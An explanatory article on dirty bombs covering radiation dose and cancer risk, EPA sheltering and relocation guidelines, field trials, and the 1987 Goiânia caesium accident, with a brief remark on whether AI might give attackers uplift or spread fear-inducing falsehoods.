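# Dirty bombs: how they do harm, and whether AI changes the risk

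## What a dirty bomb is and how radiation harms people

A dirty bomb, known technically as a radiological dispersal device, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Most people picture a conventional explosive, such as dynamite, combined with radioactive material. The *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian uses of radioactive material, uses the term in that sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs*, a short briefing for US legislators, treats the explosive version as one type of dispersal device. The wider meaning is more useful for thinking about radiation, because the dose people receive depends on where the material ends up, however it got there. No terrorist is known to have detonated a dirty bomb.

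### Dirty bombs, nuclear weapons and hidden sources

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which a splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split other nuclei. Only a few materials can sustain this reaction, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The caesium or cobalt in a hospital machine cannot sustain it in any quantity, so a dirty bomb cannot cause a nuclear explosion. The NRC says a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb. It expects a nuclear bomb's radioactive cloud to cover up to thousands of square miles, and a dirty bomb's contamination to reach a few blocks or miles.

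An improvised nuclear device is a nuclear weapon that a group builds from stolen fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction). According to *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), a chapter of a National Academies assessment of US defences, such a device would probably be unreliable and its yield hard to predict. Even so, it could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people in a major city. The main obstacle to building one is getting the fissile material.

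A dirty bomb needs no fissile material, only radioactive sources, which are more available and often less secure. The committee therefore judged the technical barriers to be much lower than for a nuclear weapon, and an attack more likely. It expected the harm to be on a smaller scale, with several city blocks closed, a long and expensive cleanup, and economic losses that might outlast the cleanup because people stay away. It did not rule out some deaths. The NRC says that in most cases the explosive would hurt people more than the radiation, and calls the dirty bomb a "weapon of mass disruption".

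A radiological exposure device is a radioactive source hidden where people will sit or pass, so that it irradiates them without their knowledge and without spreading any material. According to *Radiological Exposure Device (RED)*, an information sheet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the danger depends on the type and amount of material, how long a person stays near it and which parts of the body the radiation reaches. Symptoms may take hours, days or weeks to appear. An explosion brings emergency crews, many of whom carry radiation detectors, but the first sign of a hidden source may be a patient with unexplained reddening of the skin. A hidden source could therefore make a small number of people very ill, while a dirty bomb would more plausibly give low doses to a large number.

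### Activity, half-life and dose

Radioactive atoms are unstable. Sooner or later each one decays, meaning its nucleus changes into another kind and gives off radiation. The activity of a piece of material is the number of decays per second, measured in becquerels. One becquerel is one decay per second, which is so small a unit that an adult's body contains several thousand becquerels of natural radioactivity, mostly from potassium and carbon. Older American documents use the curie, which is 37 billion becquerels.

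A source's activity falls at a rate set by its half-life, the time in which half of the atoms decay. If a source starts with activity A₀ and has half-life T, its activity after a time t is A₀ × 2^(−t/T). Technetium-99m, which hospitals use for imaging, has a half-life of six hours, so one-sixteenth of it is left after a day and almost none after a weekend. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so nearly 80% remains after ten years and about 10% after a century. Caesium spread in a street would therefore remain a source of radiation for several generations unless someone removed it.

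The harm a radioactive source does depends on the dose, which is the energy its radiation leaves in each kilogram of tissue. A strong source behind thick lead does nothing to a person on the other side, but the same source in a pocket can kill. Dose is measured in grays, and one gray is one joule per kilogram. A dose of 4 grays to the whole body can be fatal, though it would warm the body by only about a thousandth of a degree Celsius. The radiation does chemical damage by knocking electrons out of atoms, which breaks molecules, including DNA.

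Some kinds of radiation do more harm per gray than others, and organs differ in how readily they develop cancer. The sievert accounts for both differences. To calculate the effective dose in sieverts, physicists multiply the dose to each organ in grays by a factor for the type of radiation (1 for gamma rays, 20 for alpha particles) and a factor for the organ (0.12 for the lungs, for instance), then add up the results. The organ factors sum to 1, so 10 milligrays of gamma rays to the whole body is an effective dose of 10 millisieverts (mSv), while 10 milligrays to the lungs alone is 1.2 mSv. American regulators still use the rem, which is one hundredth of a sievert.

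Effective dose is a planning tool calculated for an average population. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, the independent body that devised it, calls it only an approximate indicator of possible risk, because lifetime cancer risk varies with age, sex and population (ICRP, 2021). Doctors use grays to assess immediate injury.

Radiation can reach a person from a source outside the body or from material inside it. People can reduce their dose from an outside source by spending less time near it, staying farther away, or keeping something solid in between. Doubling the distance from a small source cuts the dose to a quarter. How far radiation penetrates depends on its type. Gamma rays pass through the body and ordinary walls, losing strength on the way. Beta particles travel a few millimetres into tissue, sometimes a centimetre. Alpha particles stop in the dead outer layer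 of the skin.

Once someone has breathed in or swallowed the material, distance and shielding no longer help, because it keeps irradiating the tissue around it until it decays or the body gets rid of it. The body handles caesium much as it handles potassium, spreading it through the muscles, and an adult excretes about half of it in roughly three months. Alpha emitters, which are nearly harmless outside the body, are among the most dangerous substances to inhale. Because the exposure continues after an intake, physicists add up the dose it will deliver over the following decades and assign the total to the year of the intake.

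Exposure to radiation is different from contamination, though people often confuse the two. Someone exposed to gamma rays from a source outside the body does not become radioactive, just as a patient does not after a chest X-ray. A contaminated person has radioactive dust on the skin or clothes, or inside the body, and can carry it elsewhere. Undressing and washing remove most of the dust on the outside. *Medical Aspects of Radiation Incidents*, a guide for emergency staff from ORISE, a US institute that trains doctors in radiation injuries, describes the risk in handling a contaminated casualty as typically minimal.

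### Sickness within weeks, cancer after years

Radiation does two quite different kinds of harm, and much of the confusion about dirty bombs comes from treating them as one.

The first kind is tissue injury, which happens when radiation kills so many cells that an organ stops working. Specialists expect no such injury below about 0.1 gray, because too few cells die. Above that threshold, the injury gets worse as the dose rises. A large dose to most of the body in a short time causes acute radiation syndrome, which starts at very roughly 1 gray. Nausea and vomiting come within hours, and the person may then feel better for days or weeks while the bone marrow fails to replace blood cells. Infection and bleeding follow. A dose of about 4 grays kills around half of those who get no medical care. A source held against the skin can also burn a hand badly even when the rest of the body receives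 little radiation.

The second kind of harm is cancer, which may appear years or decades later. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe. Doctors usually cannot tell whether radiation caused a particular case.

To estimate the odds, regulators use the linear no-threshold model. It assumes that the added risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, with no safe level. The usual coefficient is about 5% per sievert:

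added lifetime risk of fatal cancer ≈ 0.05 × effective dose in sieverts

A dose of 100 mSv therefore adds half a percentage point to a person's risk of dying of cancer, which for Americans is a rise from roughly 20% to 20.5%. Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* gives a consistent estimate from the NRC, that an extra 1 mSv every year raises the lifetime risk from 20% to 20.35%. That is the increase expected from 70 years of 1 mSv at 5% per sievert. The added risk roughly doubles if all cancers are counted instead of only fatal ones. An Oxford team led by Angela McLean estimated that if 100 people each received a brief dose of 100 mSv, one would develop cancer because of it and 42 would develop cancer from other causes, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford review*.

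The formula is meant for low and moderate doses. At 5 grays in an afternoon, cancer is the lesser worry.

The evidence for a straight-line relationship between dose and cancer risk comes largely from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the ICRP (2007), cancer risk among them is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays. Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates increasingly hides any effect. If 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv, for example, the model predicts 5 cancer deaths in addition to the roughly 2,000 that would have occurred anyway. Chance alone makes that 2,000 vary by about 40 in either direction, so no study of those people could detect the additional 5.

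The low end of the line is an extrapolation. Cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to low doses, which would make the true risk smaller than the line implies. Regulators already allow for some of this by roughly halving the slope seen at high doses to get the 5% coefficient. But repair is imperfect, and recent large studies of nuclear workers suggest that low doses do raise cancer risk. A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to reconsider the linear model. In a rule proposal of July 2026, the agency cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv. It acknowledged that the margin of error at very low doses includes no effect at all, but it found no alternative with enough scientific support and kept the linear relationship as the basis for its limits. It did propose to drop the separate rule that operators keep pushing doses down below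 the limits, a dispute that bears on how thorough the cleanup after an attack must be. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions based on the claim that small doses are good for people, noting that no authoritative scientific advisory body supports it as a basis for regulation.

The linear model is best read as a cautious estimate of the harm from a dirty bomb's radiation. Planners can use it where the harm cannot be observed, but the true figure may be lower, possibly zero.

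### Everyday doses for comparison

Everyone receives radiation from rocks, food, space and, most of all, radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026), from Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, reports that the United Nations committee that compiles these figures now estimates the world average from natural sources at 3.0 mSv a year. The earlier estimate, still widely used, was 2.4 mSv, and most of the change comes from better data and methods. The table applies the 5% coefficient to this and other common doses.

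| Dose | Effective dose (mSv) | Added risk of fatal cancer under the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| One flight across the United States | 0.035 | 1 in 570,000 |
| US yearly limit for the public, above background | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| World average natural background, one year | 3.0 | 1 in 6,700 |
| US average from all sources, one year | 6.2 | 1 in 3,200 |
| CT scan of the spine | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
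| US yearly limit for radiation workers | 50 | 1 in 400 |

Australia's natural background radiation is about 1.7 mSv a year. An Australian who moves somewhere with average background radiation receives an extra 1.3 mSv a year, which is more than the US allows a licensed facility to add to a member of the public's annual dose. Few people would consider that move a radiation hazard. Acute radiation syndrome begins at a much higher dose, about that of a hundred spine scans received all at once.

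### Where strong sources are used

Most of the radioactive material that could be used in a dirty bomb is in everyday use. Hospitals use it to treat tumours, manufacturers to sterilise medical equipment, and inspectors to look for flaws in welds. Oil and gas companies lower it into boreholes to study the rock. In most of these uses the material is in a sealed source, a capsule that lets radiation out but keeps the substance in. The NRC and the US states that share its regulatory work administer more than 22,000 licences for radioactive materials, and the NRC considers the vast majority of those materials useless for a dirty bomb. Many are too weak or decay too fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks sources in five categories by how dangerous they are, and security efforts focus on the most dangerous categories.

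Caesium-137 is often discussed in connection with dirty bombs. It is widely used, notably in irradiators that treat blood for transfusion. Its penetrating gamma rays can irradiate people who never touch it, and its 30-year half-life makes contamination a problem for decades. Many irradiators contain it as caesium chloride, a salt that dissolves in water. If the capsule fails, the caesium can move into soil, concrete and the human body, which makes it hard to clean up. This happened in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, in an accident that remains the closest real parallel to a dirty bomb.

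Two questions remain about dirty bombs. The first is what kind of harm a city should expect: acute radiation syndrome, added cancers too few to detect, or mainly fear, closed streets and high costs. The second is whether AI changes the likelihood or size of that harm. An AI model might help an attacker do something that other public tools would not, which researchers call uplift. AI might also worsen the aftermath even if it played no part in making or using the device. The National Academies committee was particularly concerned that AI-generated falsehoods could increase people's dread of radiation and lead them to ignore advice that would protect them.

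## How contamination turns into radiation dose, and why few people would die

An explosion can spread the radioactive material in a dirty bomb but cannot add to it, so the more people the material reaches, the less each of them is likely to get. Emergency planners estimate individual doses by tracing the material from its release, through the air, onto the ground and into or near the body. They use these estimates to decide who should stay indoors, who should leave and who can go home. The estimates also give a rough idea of how many people would die.

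### From the release to the body

Some of the material stays near the explosion. Wind carries the rest away in a cloud, or plume, and turbulence mixes the plume with clean air as it travels. If the plume doubles in length, width and height, it fills eight times the volume, so each breath inside it contains an eighth as much radioactive material. Material also settles out of the plume, leaving less in the air farther on. The dose therefore tends to fall with distance, but unevenly. Winds shift, and tall buildings channel them, so one street may be much more contaminated than the next.

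The EPA, the US Environmental Protection Agency, distinguishes three ways in which people receive a dose in the first days. Gamma rays from the passing plume reach them from outside. They breathe in material from the plume, and later some that has settled and risen again as dust. Finally, the material on streets, roofs and soil irradiates anyone nearby, which planners call groundshine. To get a projected dose, planners add the three together:

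projected dose = dose from the plume outside the body + dose from the ground + dose from inhaled material

After a single explosion the plume soon passes, but groundshine keeps exposing people for as long as they stay, so over months it can become the larger part of the dose. Moving away helps less on contaminated ground than near a single capsule. Someone who walks ten metres across a contaminated square still has contamination on all sides, and would have to leave the area or go indoors to reduce their dose much.

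Contaminated food and water are a slower route of exposure, and authorities can block them more easily. The EPA guidelines call for taking food off the market if it would give people 5 millisieverts (mSv) a year. For drinking water, the level is 1 mSv a year for children and for pregnant or nursing women, and 5 mSv for everyone else. These controls only work if people know about the contamination. In Goiânia, families handled caesium at home for days without knowing what it was.

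### Staying in, leaving and washing

US authorities would consider telling people to shelter or evacuate if they expected doses of 10 to 50 mSv over the first four days. The EPA chose four days because it estimated that officials would need about that long to take measurements, make decisions and prepare for any longer-term action. Below 10 mSv it recommends against evacuation, because moving large numbers of people is itself dangerous. Under the linear model, 10 mSv adds a 1 in 2,000 risk of fatal cancer, so the EPA is in effect judging that a smaller risk does not justify a hurried evacuation.

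Evacuations can kill people. The EPA cites at least 106 deaths caused by the evacuation of the Houston area before Hurricane Rita in 2005, when an estimated two-thirds or more of those who left had no need to. In Japan in 2011, more than 1,000 people died during evacuations after the earthquake, tsunami and reactor accident, most of them elderly hospital patients. But in an earlier study of 50 large evacuations, the NRC found only one in which the evacuation itself killed anyone.

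Evacuation can prevent the whole dose if people get out before the plume arrives, but a dirty bomb gives no warning, so people in a city would probably be setting out as the plume passed. A car offers little protection, since the air inside quickly becomes much like the air outside, even with the windows and vents shut. The EPA therefore prefers sheltering wherever it protects people at least as well as evacuation, and suggests that it may be safest to shelter first and leave once officials know which routes are clean.

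Buildings reduce the dose because outside air leaks in slowly, so people inhale less of the contamination, and because walls absorb some of the gamma rays. Planners describe the shielding from walls with a dose reduction factor. A factor of 10 means that someone inside receives a tenth of the outdoor dose. Large buildings generally protect better than small ones. The EPA puts the effectiveness of sheltering anywhere from zero to almost 100%, depending on the building and how long the plume lasts. Once officials confirm that the plume has gone, people may need to open the windows to let out contaminated air that has leaked in.

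People who were outdoors can reduce their dose by changing their clothes and washing. A folded handkerchief over the nose and mouth may reduce what they inhale. Potassium iodide tablets would probably be useless, because they protect the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, and a dirty bomb is unlikely to contain any.

All this depends on people finding out about the radiation in time. The National Academies committee thought responders would probably identify a device that used explosives as radiological early enough to limit the effects on health.

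### If 10,000 people each receive 20 millisieverts

Suppose 10,000 residents of a contaminated district each receive 20 mSv, about as much as from two CT scans of the spine or nearly seven years of average natural background radiation. Acute radiation syndrome begins at about 50 times that dose, so none of them becomes ill from the radiation in the following weeks.

For cancer, the linear model gives:

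10,000 people × 0.02 sieverts × 0.05 deaths per sievert = 10 deaths

These deaths would come years or decades later, in a group where roughly 2,000 people would die of cancer anyway. Each person's risk of dying of cancer would rise from about 20% to 20.1%. Ten extra deaths would be too few to distinguish from chance variation. The true number might be lower, possibly zero, because the linear model is uncertain at low doses.

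The estimate would be the same if half the residents received 40 mSv and the other half nothing, because the linear model depends only on the total dose. Acute radiation syndrome, however, depends on the highest individual doses, and a few people close to the device could receive far more than the average. A claim that few people would die therefore needs separate support for the people nearby and for the many farther away.

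The formula is also misleading when planners apply it to very small doses across large populations. If a million people each receive 0.2 mSv, the total dose is the same, so the linear model again predicts 10 deaths, even though each person gets that much radiation from nature in under a month. The International Commission on Radiological Protection advises against predicting deaths this way in such cases.

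### Why the same district might still close

The EPA advises relocation if people would receive more than 20 mSv in the first year, or more than 5 mSv in any later year. People relocate for weeks, months or longer to avoid a low dose that keeps accumulating, whereas they evacuate within hours to avoid a high dose over a short time.

The table shows how far apart the two decisions are. It assumes that the whole dose comes from the ground, at a steady rate.

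| Dose from a year in the area | Dose in four days | What the EPA guidelines imply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mSv | 0.05 mSv | Stay, and clean up where practical |
| 20 mSv | 0.2 mSv | At the threshold for relocation; no urgent evacuation |
| 200 mSv | 2 mSv | Relocate; no urgent evacuation |
| 900 mSv | 10 mSv | Shelter or evacuate at once, then relocate |

The ground in the third row has ten times the contamination that the first-year guideline allows for living there, but someone could spend four days on it and receive a smaller radiation dose than the average person gets from nature in a year. A street can therefore be fairly safe to walk through and still be closed to residents.

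With caesium-137, the guideline for later years is usually the stricter one, because radioactive decay reduces the dose by only about 2% a year. A district at 20 mSv in the first year would still be at 19.5 mSv in the second, nearly four times the 5 mSv limit. Decay alone would take 60 years to bring the dose down to that limit. A home at 10 mSv in the first year would meet the first-year guideline but exceed the limit in the second year unless rain or cleaning halved the dose in the meantime.

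The guidelines look less excessive over a longer period. If 10,000 people stayed for 30 years in the district that started at 20 mSv a year, and only radioactive decay reduced the contamination, each would receive about 440 mSv. The linear model then gives about 220 deaths, compared with 10 from one year's exposure. This is an overestimate, because rain washes caesium off hard surfaces and people clean their streets, but the dose that builds up over decades is why authorities would not send everyone home just because one year's dose is small.

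Most residents would receive considerably less than the projected dose, because the EPA's standard calculations for relocation ignore the shielding people get indoors and assume that they never leave the contaminated area, even to go to work. The EPA says that its guidelines do not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe. They are for emergencies, and are much looser than the limit of 1 mSv a year that US regulators apply to the public dose from licensed facilities. The NRC proposed in July 2026 to keep that limit.

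The EPA sets no numerical level for the final cleanup. It leaves that choice to officials and residents, who must weigh the remaining dose against the wish to resume normal life. The level they choose strongly affects the cost.

### What models and field trials found about casualties

In the first hours after an attack, computer projections of radiation dose would be based on guesses. Officials would have little or no data on how much material had escaped, and the wind at the scene might differ from the wind at the nearest weather station. Overestimating the release by a factor of two would double every projected dose. Emergency teams correct the projections with measurements on the ground, typically by holding a detector about a metre above the surface. The EPA regards projections as uncertain until those measurements arrive, and suggests that officials could tell people to shelter in the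 meantime.

Researchers who study dirty bombs before any attack also have to choose the scenario, so their results are a better guide to the kind of harm than to the number of deaths. Experts have mostly agreed on the kind of harm. According to the physicist Peter Zimmerman, government and outside experts told a Senate committee that a dirty bomb could do economic harm but was unlikely to kill or injure people beyond the area that the explosives destroyed. Three months later, in 2002, the US attorney general nevertheless said that such a device could cause "mass death and injury".

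In guidance for emergency responders, Musolino, Harper and colleagues halved the recommended distance for the initial hazard zone, where acute health effects are possible, from 500 metres to 250. They based the change on later experiments and on models of wind among tall buildings. The zone is a precaution for crews who arrive before anyone has taken measurements, and most people inside it might not become ill. But the people whose doses need the most urgent attention would plausibly be within a few hundred metres of the explosion, and the blast would also endanger the closest of them.

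Israel has tested dirty bombs. Staff from its Dimona reactor carried out 20 explosions over four years, ending in 2014, most of them in the Negev desert, according to KSL's *Israel built, exploded 'dirty bombs' in nuclear test*, which draws on an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz. The researchers, who described the project as purely defensive, found high radiation at the centre of the blasts but concluded that particles carried by the wind posed no serious danger apart from their psychological effect. These are a government project's own conclusions, summarised by a newspaper, and a desert is a poor stand-in for a crowded street. Still, the results fit what planners would expect from dilution.

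The Canadian trials of 2012 were more open but had a narrower purpose, which was to measure where the radioactive material went. Green, Erhardt and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the Full-scale Radiological Dispersal Device Field Trials*, describe three explosive releases of short-lived radioactive material, which Defence R&D Canada, the country's defence research agency, carried out with Canadian and foreign partners. The agency reported that the results were already being used in existing models, and that it would share them with allies to improve future risk assessments. Modellers who compared their predictions with the measurements found that they could get a better match by changing their assumptions. Planners can therefore use the trial data to check the early steps of the calculation, from the release to where the material lands, but the trials did not produce a casualty estimate.

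### Why governments gave up radiological weapons

Several governments once considered using radioactive material as a weapon of war, but no army is known to have put such a weapon into service. Some people saw these weapons as a cheaper substitute for a nuclear bomb. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, Egypt and Iraq.

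The American and Soviet efforts to develop radiological weapons date from the 1940s and 1950s, and The MIT Press Reader's *Death Dust* attributes their rise and fall to several interrelated causes. The material was hard to produce, dangerous to handle, and lost strength in storage. Nuclear weapons also made it largely redundant, since they produced fallout as well as an enormous blast. Iraq told United Nations inspectors that it had tested a radiological bomb in 1987 and dropped the project because the radiation levels were disappointing.

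These governments had reactors, trained scientists and military budgets, and still found other weapons more effective at killing people. That supports the view that scattered radioactive material is a poor weapon for causing mass death. It is much weaker evidence about whether terrorists would want such a weapon, because an army needs to stop enemy soldiers quickly, and radiation sickness can take days or weeks to disable them, while a terrorist group might be satisfied with frightening a city and closing a district.

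### The case for higher death tolls

James Acton, Brooke Rogers and Zimmerman argued in *Beyond the Dirty Bomb* (2007) that some radiological attacks could kill many more people than a dirty bomb is usually estimated to kill.

Physics does not rule out a dirty bomb whose radiation kills many people. A large enough dose is fatal, and the low death estimates describe the attacks that planners consider most plausible, not the worst imaginable. No terrorist is known to have detonated even an ordinary dirty bomb, so the lack of a precedent does not settle whether such an attack could happen. Much of the published research simulates a limited set of scenarios, which cannot show how likely an exceptional attack would be.

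The main reply is that an attack on that scale would be harder to carry out than an ordinary dirty bombing, partly because it would require more skill and expose the attackers more to their own material. Any radiological attack takes more money, planning and technical ability than a conventional bombing, and many groups have shown no interest in one. Seventeen years after the dissent, the National Academies committee still expected harm on the scale of several city blocks, with the number of any deaths depending on the explosion, the material and how close people were. The best estimate is still that an ordinary dirty bomb would cause few radiation deaths, but the evidence does not justify the same confidence about every possible radiological attack.

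## The Goiânia accident of 1987

No attack has tested these estimates. But in September 1987, caesium chloride from a medical machine spread through part of Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million, and killed four people. *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Brazilian experts, is the main account. Its chronology comes from interviews that agree on most points.

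### From a derelict clinic to people's homes

Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic moved to new premises. It took one treatment machine and left another, which contained caesium-137. The clinic's licence required it to report such a change to Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN), but it did not notify CNEN properly. The ownership of the remaining contents was in dispute. Most of the building was then demolished, but the treatment rooms were left standing, derelict, and vagrants apparently used them.

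Two men had heard that the site held valuable equipment. Between 10 and 13 September 1987 they took away the part of the machine that contained the source, hoping to sell it as scrap. Both were vomiting by 13 September and blamed something they had eaten. On 15 September one of them saw a doctor, who diagnosed an allergic reaction to bad food. The capsule ruptured at the other man's home, and a scrap dealer bought the pieces on 18 September.

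That night the dealer noticed that the material glowed blue. He thought it might be valuable, or even supernatural, and took it into his house. Over the next three days, neighbours, relatives and friends came to look at it. From 21 September he and a friend gave away fragments about the size of rice grains. Several people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. The dealer's brother took some home and put it on the table during a meal, and his six-year-old daughter handled it while eating with her fingers.

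The dealer's wife was ill by then. A hospital told her, too, that she had reacted to something she had eaten, and sent her home to rest. Her mother nursed her for two days, then returned to her own home, some distance from Goiânia, with a significant amount of caesium on her. Meanwhile, two of the dealer's employees, aged 18 and 22, were recovering lead from the scrap.

The IAEA thought the salt's blue glow and solubility had changed the course of the accident. Without them, it might have resembled one in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, in 1983, when a cobalt source caused little contamination and no deaths.

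### How the radiation came to light

By 28 September the dealer's wife was convinced the powder was making people ill. She and one of the employees put the remains of the source in a bag, took it by bus to the city's public health department and told a doctor there that it was "killing her family". The doctor left the bag on his desk for some time, then grew worried and moved it to a chair in the courtyard.

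Hospital doctors had been treating the patients for food poisoning, skin disease or tropical infections. That same day one of them began to suspect radiation, and colleagues put him in touch with a physicist who was visiting the city. The next morning the physicist borrowed a radiation meter from an office that prospected for uranium. While he was still some distance from the health department, the reading went off the scale whichever way he pointed the meter. He assumed it was broken and went back for another. The replacement convinced him there was a strong source nearby, and he arrived just in time to talk the fire brigade out of throwing the bag into a river.

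State officials at first found his story hard to believe. By evening they had mobilised the police and civil defence and chosen the Olympic stadium to screen people in. CNEN's first team arrived from Rio de Janeiro, more than 1,300 kilometres away, just after midnight. By 3 October the responders had found seven main contaminated sites, evacuated the nearby homes and stopped further serious exposure. A helicopter survey of the city's 67 square kilometres found only one more contaminated spot, a minor one.

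The physicist took the measurements 16 days after the source was removed. For at least the last 11 of those days, caesium was loose in places where people lived and worked.

### Who died and who survived

Responders screened about 112,000 people, equivalent to one resident in nine, and found contamination on or in 249 of them. In 120 cases the caesium was only on the outside and came off easily. The other 129 people also had it inside their bodies. Twenty people needed hospital treatment, 28 had radiation burns, and one patient needed an amputation.

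A laboratory estimated patients' doses by counting damaged chromosomes in their white blood cells and comparing the counts with those that known doses produce. It estimated that 21 people had received more than 1 gray, including eight who had received more than 4 grays. Four of the eight died of acute radiation syndrome in late October. The table gives the doses of the people in this account.

| Person | Estimated dose (grays) | Outcome |
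|---|---|---|
| Scrap dealer | 7.0 | Survived |
| Dealer's niece, 6 | 6.0 | Died 23 October |
| Dealer's wife, 38 | 5.7 | Died 23 October |
| Employee, 18 | 5.3 | Died 28 October |
| Employee, 22 | 4.5 | Died 27 October |
| Mother of the dealer's wife | 4.3 | Survived |
| Employee who carried the bag | 3.0 | Survived |
| Doctor at the health department | 1.3 | Survived |

The dealer survived despite having the highest estimated dose in the table. The IAEA suggested that he lived because he spent more time out of the house than his wife, so his dose was spread over separate periods, which generally does less damage than the same dose all at once. The estimates are rough. The laboratory calibrated its method on brief exposures, whereas many of the victims were exposed on and off for days, and laboratories abroad calculated lower doses from the same people's blood.

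The six-year-old had taken in more caesium than anyone else. By the time she died, a month after the meal, the caesium inside her had given her a dose of about 4 grays. Doctors treated patients with internal contamination with Prussian blue, a drug that makes the body excrete caesium faster. No one had used it so extensively after a radiation accident before. It worked, and when one patient stopped taking it, excretion slowed to its normal rate.

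Contaminated patients posed little danger to the people who treated them. Medical staff each received less than 5 mSv over the three months of hospital care, even though some patients' sweat kept recontaminating the patients' own skin. Fear still delayed some help. Most of Goiânia's doctors were reluctant to take part, and the first 11 patients in the city's general hospital lay unattended until specialists arrived. The hospital's staff had no training in radiation injuries and were on strike.

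### Strict limits and a large amount of waste

On the first night the physicist and local officials had to decide which homes to evacuate. They chose those where the dose rate exceeded 2.5 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) an hour. The physicist had started from the limit for radiation workers, 50 mSv a year, which comes to 25 microsieverts an hour over 2,000 working hours. He divided it by ten because the limit for the public used to be a tenth of the limit for workers. Residents spend more hours at home than workers spend at work, but CNEN expected the cleanup to take only about three months and judged that the two differences would roughly cancel out. The arithmetic supports this, even for someone who never left the house:

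2.5 microsieverts per hour × 2,190 hours ≈ 5.5 mSv

After about a week CNEN raised the threshold to 10 microsieverts an hour, without changing its target of 5 mSv a year. A full year at 10 microsieverts an hour would be 88 mSv. CNEN multiplied this by 0.75 for the share of time people spend at home, by 0.2 because the average dose rate in a house is lower than the highest reading, and by 0.4 for the effect of cleaning and weather:

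88 mSv × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.4 ≈ 5 mSv

For each factor, CNEN used the most cautious value in the range it thought possible. The target was also strict, since international guidance at the time did not normally recommend evacuation for less than 50 mSv a year. The IAEA attributed the choice to political and social pressure.

The cleanup followed similar limits of 5 mSv in the first year and 1 mSv a year after that. Many of the homes and gardens that Brazilian crews treated were too lightly contaminated to warrant relocation under the EPA's current guidelines.

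Surveyors found significant contamination in 85 houses, and the authorities evacuated about 200 people from 41 of them. Thirty of the houses were fit to live in again within two weeks. Crews demolished seven homes and dug up the soil around the worst sites. They also cleaned 45 public places, including pavements, bars and shops, and about 50 vehicles. Responders had expected rain to wash the caesium into the ground or the drains, but hot weather dried the soil and wind carried contaminated dust onto roof tiles, where it became the main source of radiation inside some houses. Vacuuming and washing the roofs reduced the dose rate by only about 20%.

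The cleanup produced 3,500 cubic metres of waste, or 275 lorry loads, and the IAEA blamed this volume directly on the strict limits. Residents and politicians did not want the waste in Goiânia, and some opposed keeping it anywhere in the state. On 16 October the authorities chose a temporary site 20 kilometres away, but the heaviest cleanup work could not start until crews had built it in mid-November. More than 700 people took part in the response, according to *Radiation sources*, a shorter IAEA article on the accident. The authorities had lifted restrictions on the main contaminated areas by mid-December, and work on the less contaminated ground around them continued until March 1988.

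### Stigma and lost sales

On the morning of 30 September, people in the affected district found streets cordoned off, with no coherent explanation. Rumours had spread overnight, and crowds went to the stadium to ask to be screened. CNEN later found that 74% of those screened had come of their own accord because they were afraid of radiation. Responders screened about 450 people for every one they found to be contaminated. People still remembered the Chernobyl disaster of the previous year, and early press coverage was sensational and often wrong.

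Sales of the state's main products, including cattle, cereals and cotton goods, fell by a quarter after the accident. Contamination of the products can hardly explain the fall, since soil and fruit needed treatment only within 50 metres of the main sites and the public water supply contained no detectable caesium. Buyers avoided goods from the entire state because of contamination concentrated in about one square kilometre of its capital.

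About 90% of the city's residents had no significant loss in their standard of living or their working lives, according to the same CNEN inquiry. But among those directly involved, about 30% had significant problems at home and about 30% at work. Some residents faced discrimination even from relatives. Odesson, a survivor, says that 56 members of his family were exposed and that people avoided them for years, according to the BBC's *Radyoaktif kapsül hurda deposuna satıldı! Goiania faciasını yaşayan Odesson anılarını yazıyor* (2026).

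CNEN answered questions by telephone day and night and distributed 250,000 leaflets about radiation. Its workers also learned that people whose homes had just been cleaned judged whether they were safe by whether the workers would accept a glass of water or a cup of coffee.

### Health in the decades since

The state government set up a health service that has continued to examine the people affected. It follows those who were contaminated or irradiated, as well as 880 workers who dealt with contaminated material or patients, according to *Systemic Arterial Hypertension in Patients Exposed to Cesium-137 in Goiânia-GO*.

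The most direct evidence on cancer comes from *Cancer incidence in the cohort exposed to Cesium-137 accident in Goiânia (Brazil)* (Curado, Oliveira and colleagues, 2019), which followed for 30 years the 102 survivors with the highest doses or the most contamination. It found seven cancers in six people, compared with 6.5 cancers expected at citywide rates. Men had 1.5 times the city's rate and women 0.6 times, but neither difference was statistically significant.

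Curado and colleagues concluded that the exposure had not increased the risk of cancer, which is more than their data can show. The uncertainty range for men ran from less than half the city's rate to almost six times that rate. Allowing only for chance, seven cases are compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 3 to 14, so the radiation could have caused seven or eight cancers in this group that the study could not detect. The comparison also did not adjust for age, although the exposed group included babies and children, who would have had few cancers in those decades whatever their dose. The result does rule out a very large increase in cancer among the survivors.

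Two studies looked for an effect in the wider city. Rahal, Rocha and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in the Incidence of Breast Cancer Following the Radiological Accident*, counted 7,365 cases of breast cancer in Goiânia between 1988 and 2012. The age-adjusted rate nearly doubled. If the accident had been the cause, they would have expected a peak about ten years later, in 1997, but the rate rose gradually until 2005 and then levelled off. They thought better diagnosis and more screening were a more likely explanation.

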